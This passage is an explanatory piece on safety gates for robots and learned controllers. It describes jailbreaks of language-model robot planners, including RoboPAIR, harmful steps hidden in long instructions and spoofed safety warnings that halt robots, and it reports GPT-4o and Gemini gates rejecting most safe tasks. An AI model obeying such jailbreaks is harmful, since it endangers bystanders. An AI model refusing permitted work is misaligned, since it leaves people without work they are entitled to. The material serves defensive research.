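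The consequences of a mistake differ too. If p is the probability that a hazard is real, H is how bad it is to ignore a real one and C is how bad it is to intervene unnecessarily, the gate should intervene when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C/(C + H). If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the warehouse gate should stop the robot at any probability above about 0.01%. If an unnecessary 5g pull-up in close formation were half as bad as hitting the ground, Auto GCAS should wait until the probability reached 33%. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why one threshold can't suit every machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also recommends evaluating monitors on missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the consequences of intervening, rather than on detection accuracy alone.

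Even in the warehouse, the threshold can be set too low, because people bypass a gate that stops the robot too often. If staff switch off the gate for 10% of the robot's working hours, every hazardous command in those hours gets through. The overall rate at which hazardous commands reach the robot then rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴ per hour, twice the rate in the 5% common-cause example. Reducing false stops is therefore part of making the gate safe. Delaying the gate's response to reduce them is dangerous, as a fatal crash in 2018 showed.

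### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's driving software and a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

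| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software predicted a collision that steering could no longer avoid, and suppressed braking for one second |
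| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Its designers had also neither listed nor allowed for the hazard of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The emergency response relied on the same faulty predictions as the normal driving, so the same errors delayed both.

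Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried about false alarms. The suppression applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no alert that the suppression had begun. If the collision still couldn't be avoided within those limits afterwards, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

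The limits on braking gave the emergency function too little power to do its job. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left, and had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Police tests showed that it could average about 9 m/s² on that road. By the same rough estimate, braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But because of the limit on how fast braking could build up, reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

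The car already had something close to a separate gate. Volvo's factory-fitted system could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent a command. So separate sensors can still interfere with each other, and a gate needs guaranteed priority at the actuator.

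Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the car was going. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

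With the factory system disabled and hard braking suppressed, preventing the crash depended on the operator. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. People are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer, so the operator was not an independent safeguard with known reliability.

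After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on during automated driving. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians anywhere on the road and brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies.

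## Can the safety gate itself be a learned component?

A learned component can work as a safety gate, but it weakens the case for a separate gate, which assumes that engineers can verify the gate. Nobody can fully verify a vision model or a language model. Designers still use learned gates because some hazards can't be detected from speeds and distances.

The warehouse robot's gate can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so it has to apply the same limits near both. It also can't tell whether an instruction is safe. "Leave the crate by the door" is harmless at most doors but dangerous at a fire exit. The gate would let the robot block the exit as long as it drove there at a permitted speed and kept its distance from everyone.

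Engineers could add a rule for fire exits, but they can't write one for every situation. For example, a request to fetch a hammer is usually ordinary but occasionally the start of an assault, and only the context shows which.

### Learned perception and learned decisions

The safest way to use a model in a gate is to limit it to perception and leave the decision to a fixed rule. A learned detector might output "person, 2.1 metres", and the rule triggers the brakes whenever a person is closer than 2.27 metres. Engineers can verify the rule completely, but they can only measure how often the detector fails, by checking whether a person was really in the aisle. They can also increase the 2.27-metre threshold for a wet floor without retraining the detector.

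Alternatively, the model receives the camera image and the proposed command and directly outputs "allow" or "stop". If it allows a dangerous command, engineers can't easily find out whether it failed to detect a person or wrongly estimated the distance or the robot's braking. A language model asked whether an instruction is safe is just as hard to diagnose. CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

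Even with a fixed rule, safety depends heavily on what a detection can change. If the detector can only add braking to what the scanner already triggers, missing a person leaves the robot as safe as it would be without the detector, provided nobody has relaxed other precautions. But if the detector can also relax the gate, labelling an object half a metre away as a pallet raises the speed limit from 0.15 to 0.91 m/s. If that object is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot will still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when they collide, even if it brakes at once.

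Unfortunately, relaxing the gate also makes the robot faster, so companies will want to do it. Synergistic Simplex accepts a similar risk by using learned lane boundaries to ignore obstacles outside the car's lane.

### Missed hazards and false stops

A detector usually outputs a score, and the gate stops the robot when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector detects more of the people who are present, but the gate also stops the robot more often when no one is there.

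In 1,000 hours of driving, say, the warehouse robot encounters 100 people in its path and 10,000 harmless objects, such as hanging plastic and stacked coats. The table uses invented error rates for one detector at three thresholds:

| Stop if the score exceeds | People missed while the gate is on | False stops | Share of stops with a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 in 100 | 10 (one every 100 hours) | 90% |
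| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 100 (one every 10 hours) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 in 100 | 1,000 (one an hour) | 9% |

Hitting a person is much worse than a needless stop, which favors a low threshold, but a low threshold also causes more false stops. At a threshold of 0.1, someone has to walk over and restart the robot every hour, and ten times out of eleven nobody was in its way. Staff with orders to ship will start looking for a way to switch the gate off. An F-16 pilot made a similar point about Auto GCAS, and Uber's engineers suppressed their own car's emergency braking because they worried about false alarms.

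Now assume that the staff never switch off the gate at the highest threshold, switch it off for 0.5% of the robot's hours at the middle one, and for 5% at the lowest. The gate misses everyone the robot encounters while it is off, so the totals become:

| Threshold | People missed with the gate on | People missed with the gate off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
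| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The most sensitive setting is now slightly worse than the least sensitive one. The real shares will vary between warehouses, so a company needs to record how long its gates are off as well as how often they stop.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better detector or a second, independent source of evidence. The company can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the robot slow to 0.5 m/s for scores between 0.1 and 0.5 and stop only above 0.5. This turns 900 of the 1,000 false stops into brief delays that don't require a restart.

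### RoboGuard

The best-known learned gate for instructions is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) designed for robots whose planner is a language model, as described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Such planners are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse.

The first of RoboGuard's two stages is a language model separate from the planner. Before the robot starts work, its designers give this model a description of the robot's abilities and some general rules, such as not harming anyone. While the robot works, the model also receives a map of the places and objects the robot has found. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in these surroundings, then writes the results in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, if the map shows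 a person in region 2, the model might write a formula that forbids the robot from going there. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it directly.

The second stage contains no learned component. A program joins the formulas into one specification,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where ∧ means "and". It then checks the planner's proposed actions against the specification, one after another. If the whole plan complies, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes behaviour that does comply. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover whether φ_safe is the right specification, because a language model wrote it.

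The RoboGuard tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Each behaviour was worded ten ways and tried in three simulated environments, giving 210 trials for every type of attack. Both the planner and RoboGuard used GPT-4o.

| How the tester asked for the harmful behaviour | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
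|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With RoboPAIR, a program that generates jailbreaks | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With RoboPAIR and full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% therefore applies to deliberate attacks, not everyday use. The unguarded planner already refused nearly all direct requests. RoboGuard didn't block any of the ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would cause false stops.

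The step-by-step reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 12.8% to 4.3% in one set of environments. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, while the rate with reasoning stayed the same.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, this result shows only that RoboGuard's true failure rate is probably below about 9%. That estimate assumes the requests were independent, but they were five wordings of each of seven behaviours.

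RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test, the tester told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard wrote the necessary restriction. If the robot's perception had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written the restriction. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

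### When the specification is wrong

A later comparison by Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found more failures. They generated new attacks for RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests, and four of them (5.7%) succeeded. They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful step among legitimate ones, and nine of the 97 (9.3%) got past RoboGuard.

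In every case, the cause was a wrong specification, which the second stage's logic applied correctly. One instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's model should have forbidden switching the oven on, but it wrote a formula that forbade switching it off. Another instruction asked the robot to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet and put it in a closet. The model forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and also required that the detector end up on the closet shelf. The second stage then enforced the attacker's goal as a safety rule.

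Taheri and colleagues built a rival system, RuleGraph, so they had an interest in finding these failures. RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and makes a separate plan for each safety rule before merging the plans. No attack succeeded in either set of tests, and RuleGraph handled 83.5% of the long instructions correctly, compared with 16.5% for RoboGuard. But it relies on language models even more heavily than RoboGuard does, because a model is also the final judge of whether a plan follows the rules. The judge never sees the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. This is a sensible precaution for any learned gate, but it doesn't prove that the gate is safe.

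### A language model for the analysis, a fixed rule for the verdict

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses a language model to check the user's command before any planning starts. The model looks for four types of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), first in the task itself, then in the surroundings, then in what it knows about the person the robot is serving, for a total of 12 combinations. For each hazard, it records the severity and whether safeguards could prevent it. It also lists missing information instead of assuming that unknown details are safe.

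The next step matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that contains conditions for preventing it. Then a fixed rule goes through these tests in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that no safeguard can prevent.
2. Defer if nobody knows whether safeguards can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
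5. Defer if the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

If someone tells the warehouse robot to take an unlabelled drum to the packing table, the model should list the drum's contents as a critical unknown, and the fourth test makes the robot ask about them. When SafeGate authorises a command, it turns the templates into conditions. Other software checks these conditions against the plan and again during execution. A violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt.

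The fixed rule makes the verdict easy to audit. For example, engineers can prove that SafeGate never authorises a command while a listed hazard has no template. But they can't prove that the model lists every hazard, and if it overlooks one, the sixth test authorises the command. SafeGate can therefore fail at the same step as RoboGuard, when a language model describes the danger.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other systems on 230 written tasks. The other systems included SELP, a planner that derives constraints from the command, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only a prompt to authorise, defer or reject.

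| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

On their own, GPT-4o and Gemini accepted no dangerous tasks, but GPT-4o blocked about half of the safe ones and Gemini nearly nine in ten. Few people would keep such a gate switched on. SafeGate did at least as well as every other system on both measures, so its advantage didn't come simply from a different threshold for blocking tasks.

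RoboGuard's 39% and the 2.3% from its own tests measure different things. The 2.3% is how often jailbreaks succeeded when RoboGuard's designers attacked its planner with requests for a few flagrant kinds of harm. The 39% is how often the gate accepted an unsafe command in the newer benchmark, which covers manipulation, navigation and assistance tasks of varying complexity. A company can't take either figure as the error rate to expect in its own warehouse.

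The evidence for SafeGate is also limited. It accepted none of 100 unsafe tasks, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate for unsafe tasks of up to about 3%. In a separate simulation it blocked all 30 tasks, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have done equally well. The tests on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

SafeGate's weakest result was on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It deferred on only 28.3% of these, while GPT-4o on its own deferred on 91.3%. Some of SafeGate's high acceptance rate may therefore come from asking too few questions.

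Neither gate can replace the laser scanner. RoboGuard processes about 4,300 tokens (short pieces of text) per check. That is acceptable before a task starts, but processing that many is probably far too slow for a gate that has to run ten times a second. A language model can block a command to send the robot to the fire exit, but the conventional gate still has to stop the robot if someone steps in front of it.

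### Using a model's caution to halt a robot

All these tests measured whether a gate is cautious enough, but an attacker can also exploit that caution. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied a simulated home robot controlled by one of four vision-language models. They found that false messages resembling ordinary safety warnings can be enough to stop the robot, without tricking the model into doing anything harmful, because it responds to them as it should to real ones. Success rates ranged from about 10% to 98%, depending on the model and the conditions.

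The researchers then tried seven sets of instructions for the models, most of them meant to make the models more sceptical. Every set that reduced the attacks also made the robot respond less to genuine hazards. Often the attack still disrupted the robot in another way, for example by making it raise false alerts or wait for confirmation instead of stopping. The tests covered the models' decisions, not physical robots, but no model that receives only the words of a warning can tell a true one from a false one with the same wording.

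Steinberg and Gal conclude that the problem should be fixed in the architecture, not the prompt. Designers shouldn't let unauthenticated messages go straight to the model that chooses the robot's actions. In the warehouse, the emergency stop buttons and the laser scanner should have their own connections to the conventional gate, which always acts on their signals. A warning from an unknown source could slow the robot and alert the supervisor, who can go and look.

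An attack that only stops a robot can still remove a safeguard, because staff may respond to the false stops by switching off the safety gate.

### What the functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508 discourages learned gates. It grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, with higher levels requiring greater risk reduction. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reports that two tables in the standard's part on software list AI as "not recommended" at level 2 and above. The reason is that AI can make it harder to show that software meets its specification, is free of design faults, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test.

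In 2022, Sovrano and Masetti described the standard as practically forbidding AI in many critical systems, although "not recommended" is not literally a ban. They also reported that standards derived from the standard, including IEC 62061 for machinery, were just as strict.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more open to learned gates, but it is only guidance. A learned gate that protects people normally falls under its usage level A1, where a neural network needs at least some additional methods, and adequate ones may not exist. DIN lists the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a project, so manufacturers can't yet treat its requirements as a settled basis for approving a learned gate.

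### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, still gives the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

The Regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, two of which concern machine learning. One covers separately sold components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, though only those systems must be assessed, not the whole machine.

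The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. The manufacturer can have it examine a representative design, approve the company's quality system or check each product individually.

These two categories depend on whether the component performs a safety function, not on whether it can issue commands. The warehouse robot's learned planner falls outside them if a separate gate provides the protection. If the company makes the gate a learned component, a notified body may have to assess it. Conventional devices that detect people are on another list, and their manufacturers can assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially requested) that cover all the relevant requirements. The law gives manufacturers a practical reason not to use a learned component as the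 gate.

The Regulation also bars the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This could affect a gate like SafeGate, which prompts the user to write a new template when it detects an unfamiliar hazard, because the manufacturer would have to prevent users from adding templates that weaken the protection. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and space. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data available for a year.

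### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". This matters because many learned components are frozen, meaning they stop learning before the machine goes on sale.

A frozen model counts as self-evolving on the broad reading. Cristal Standards (2025), in advice for industry, argues that the model evolved during training and that its behaviour is hard to predict whether or not it continues to learn. On this reading, most machine-learning components with a safety function would need third-party assessment. The narrow reading covers only components that keep changing after the machine goes on sale.

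The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale as "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, and that phrase suggests later changes. The law's purpose supports the broader reading. One ground for putting a product on the compulsory list is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and that uncertainty is much the same for a frozen network.

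The dispute may make little difference at first for a frozen person detector sold separately. Even on the narrow reading, the manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by following suitable harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet.

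The dispute matters more when a robot maker builds a frozen gate into its own machine. Under the broad reading, a notified body must assess the gate, while under the narrow one the maker can do its own assessment of the robot, unless the robot belongs to another listed category. The maker would be wise to consult a notified body before finishing the design.

### The Digital Omnibus

A learned safety component in a machine could also have fallen under the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. To avoid applying two sets of rules to one machine, the EU changed this in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, such as those on risk management, data quality,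 human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

Those AI-specific requirements are not in the Machinery Regulation yet. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to make them apply, and EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The meaning of "self-evolving" may matter again then, because the AI Act generally treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen gate does not need that assessment, the new requirements might not apply to it either.

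A company that sells a learned gate in February 2027 will still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, including that faults and errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. It will have to show that a neural network meets these requirements without AI-specific harmonised standards under the Regulation to follow. Harmonised standards for the AI Act can provide part of the missing guidance once they exist, because the Omnibus allows manufacturers to rely on them until the Machinery Regulation has its own.

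## When should a component gain or lose authority?

Companies seldom leave a component at its first authority level. They are usually under pressure to raise it, because approving every suggestion takes people's time. The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres.

### Google's data-centre cooling

The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from servers use a lot of electricity. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended better settings for this equipment. Its neural networks were trained on past sensor data to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check its recommendations against the operating limits. In a live data centre, cooling used 40% less energy while the recommendations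 were switched on.

Google's AI system for data centre cooling was advisory, because operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

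In August 2018, Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. It predicts the effects of many combinations of actions and discards those whose predicted effects are too uncertain. From the rest, it picks the actions that should use the least energy while satisfying operator-defined safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checks these actions against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. Operators can switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

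The AI had become command-capable, with a conventional gate on site. Google limited the AI's new authority by confining it to a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

At launch, the cooling was 12% more efficient than it had been historically, and nine months later it was about 30% more efficient. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the AI's learning from other changes at the sites. Neither figure is comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from switching recommendations on and off. The announcement also omits the number of actions the on-site check rejected, which would be more useful than the savings for judging whether the promotion was safe.

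### Later trials

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar algorithm on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, as reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence of savings than Google's before-and-after comparison, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

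*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that set the fan speeds and water valves of a commercial data centre's cooling units. The controller saved 14–21% of the cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments and violated no safety or operational constraint.

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller advised operators before it controlled the plant directly. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the controller learned on a simulator, and operators then entered its values into the control system by hand. In early 2022, it controlled the plant directly for 35 days. Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI* reports that the plant formally adopted the controller after it had run a distillation column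 for almost a year. After the successful 35-day test, Yokogawa and the plant's owner told Automation World, in *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, that experienced operators still had to intervene in many situations.

Successes like these are still rather rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

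### One-click commands at CERN

Google's operators wanted less manual work, which they could have had without giving up approval. The *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* keeps operator approval but reduces it to a click. FIT is the part of CERN's ALICE experiment that triggers data collection, so the experiment can't record physics data without it.

After the read-only pilot, the assistant would offer "Quick Commands", each of which runs one procedure that experts have approved in advance, with limits on its parameters. For example, one resets a particular group of circuit boards under conditions known to be safe. After the operator previews and confirms a command, the control software checks the detector's state and blocks the command if, for instance, the particle beam is in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicts with the command.

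These commands make it much easier to carry out a wrong suggestion. The limits on each command therefore matter more, since an operator busy with an alarm may confirm without reading the preview.

Having an operator approve each proposal works better for occasional faults than for continuous adjustment. A cooling system that proposes new settings every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and most operators would stop reading the proposals within a week.

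The proposal would measure the assistant's accuracy by having operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It would also track the time to diagnose a fault, manual interventions per shift, and operators' workload and trust. These are reasonable measures of usefulness, but they would be weak grounds for removing the confirmation step. For example, manual interventions could fall because the detector runs better or because operators have stopped looking for problems.

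### Running in parallel

Before a component controls anything, engineers can run it alongside the existing controller, giving it the same live data but no connection to the actuators. This is often called shadow mode. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, places shadow mode after tests on physical hardware and before supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

For the warehouse robot, a new learned planner would compute a command ten times a second while the old planner drove. Engineers would log both planners' commands and study the largest disagreements. A disagreement can result from overly strict constraints rather than a mistake by the new planner. When Luo and colleagues compared the AI's decisions with the old controller's, they found several cases in which the old controller had taken an action that the AI's constraints prohibited. The AI would have done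 the same if allowed, so the team relaxed the constraints.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller in a hotel that has proposed valve positions for 104 air-conditioning units since September 2026 without moving any valve. The trial soon showed that the fans in one type of unit were off 23% of the time, although the exported data had shown them as always on. For those units, the controller also tended to propose opening the valve fully or closing it fully.

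Like a test on recorded data, shadow mode can't show what happens once the component's own commands change the scene. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that their tests show the controller is fit to take control. They say a trial with real control is needed to show that it outperforms the old one.

A model can predict the old controller's results well without learning what its own actions do. Luo and colleagues found that their early models often ignored the proposed action and relied on the state of the plant, because the old controller had nearly always done the same thing. The usual accuracy measure did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests with known answers, such as whether the predicted energy use changes correctly when one chiller runs instead of two. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

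### A fresh hazard analysis and a limited trial

When a component starts to issue commands, the old hazard analysis no longer covers it, because that analysis relied on a person to catch bad suggestions. Engineers need to ask what happens if each possible command is wrong, late, repeated or missing. Boeing did not thoroughly reconsider MCAS after expanding its authority, and that failure contributed to two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

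They also have to write down what the person used to know, which is hard. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. The eventual list had 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Some of the rules conflicted, which at times left no permitted action. Misra and colleagues say that passing their benchmark doesn't replace site-specific hazard studies or management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before changing its equipment or procedures.

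The first trial with real control should be small enough that a mistake does little harm. The warehouse company could start with one robot in one closed aisle at 0.5 m/s, a speed from which it can stop in 11 cm. If that goes well, the company could raise the speed or open a second aisle, but preferably not both in the same week, because it would not know which change had caused a new problem.

### How many hours are enough?

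If a component's failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). This probability is 5% when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the component would have had less than a 5% chance of running for n hours without failing, which is why the rule of thumb treats 3/n as an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence.

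A fleet of 100 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to accumulate the three million failure-free hours needed to show less than one failure per million hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The trials and proposals in this field involve far fewer hours. The hotel controller's software allows a unit to move from shadow to active control after at least five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40%. Eide and Holt propose at least 400 supervised hours before a care-home robot earns conditional autonomy. The table gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible after each period, assuming that no failure occurred:

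| Period | Hours | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel controller, minimum time in shadow mode | 5 | One every 1.7 hours |
| Eide and Holt's supervised operation | 400 | One every 133 hours |
| Chemical plant, first test of direct control | 840 | One every 280 hours |
| Zhan and colleagues' experiments | 2,000 | One every 667 hours |
| Target of one failure per million hours | 3,000,000 | One every 1,000,000 hours |

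The controller Zhan and colleagues tested could plausibly still violate a constraint once every 667 hours, or about 13 times a year. That rate may be tolerable in a data centre with a working fallback, but it would be unacceptable for a robot if each violation could injure someone.

Meeting Eide and Holt's criterion doesn't show that a robot's true intervention rate is within their limit of 0.25 per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot with no interventions in 400 hours could still have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Confirming the limit with 95% confidence would take 1,200 hours without an intervention.

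The calculation also depends on the test hours resembling future operation. A thousand hours in the same quiet aisle provide little evidence about performance in a crowded one. If every robot in a fleet runs the same model, one unusual object can cause all of them to fail, so their hours are not fully independent.

### What a verified gate leaves to be shown

A gate reduces the evidence needed to trust a learned component, because the component no longer has to prevent every accident by itself. Suppose the target is still one uncaught hazardous command per million hours, and engineers have established that the gate misses one hazardous command in 1,000. The planner may then issue one hazardous command per 1,000 hours. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 hours without a hazardous command, instead of three million. The fleet of 100 robots would accumulate those hours in just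 over two days.

The requirement rises quickly if some hazardous commands have causes that also disable the gate. The planner needs about 33,000 clean hours if the gate can't catch 1% of hazardous commands, and about 153,000 if it can't catch 5%. The 3,000-hour figure therefore depends on a thorough search for shared causes.

The gate also makes the planner's mistakes easier to count, because a hazardous command that could otherwise end the trial in an accident usually results in a stop and a log entry. Ten genuine interventions in 20,000 hours would still be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the planner issues fewer than one hazardous command per 1,000 hours.

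The planner's testing must still cover hazards that the gate doesn't detect, such as a crate leaking in the robot's arm. It must also show that the robot gets its work done without relying on the gate to stop it at every pallet.

### When to take authority away

The evidence for a promotion applies to a particular model, set of sensors and environment. When one of these changes, the component should lose authority until someone has checked whether the evidence still holds. For the warehouse robot's learned planner, the rules might be:

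| Trigger | How the robot detects it | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | The camera can't read a test pattern at the charging station | Limit the speed to 0.5 m/s |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The aisle isn't on the approved map, or the lighting is outside the tested range | Stop and let the supervisor choose the route |
| Model update | The model's signature doesn't match the approved version | Run the new model in shadow mode while the old one drives |
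| Rising gate interventions | Seven or more in 100 hours, when two are normal | Return to the previous planner and investigate |

Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main water pipe. The limit for the main pipe was 45°F, and the AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still comply. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have sent 47°F water into the main pipe until the AI adapted. A recalibration should therefore trigger a check, even though it makes the readings more accurate.

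For unfamiliar conditions, Luo and colleagues used ten neural networks trained on the same data. The AI kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

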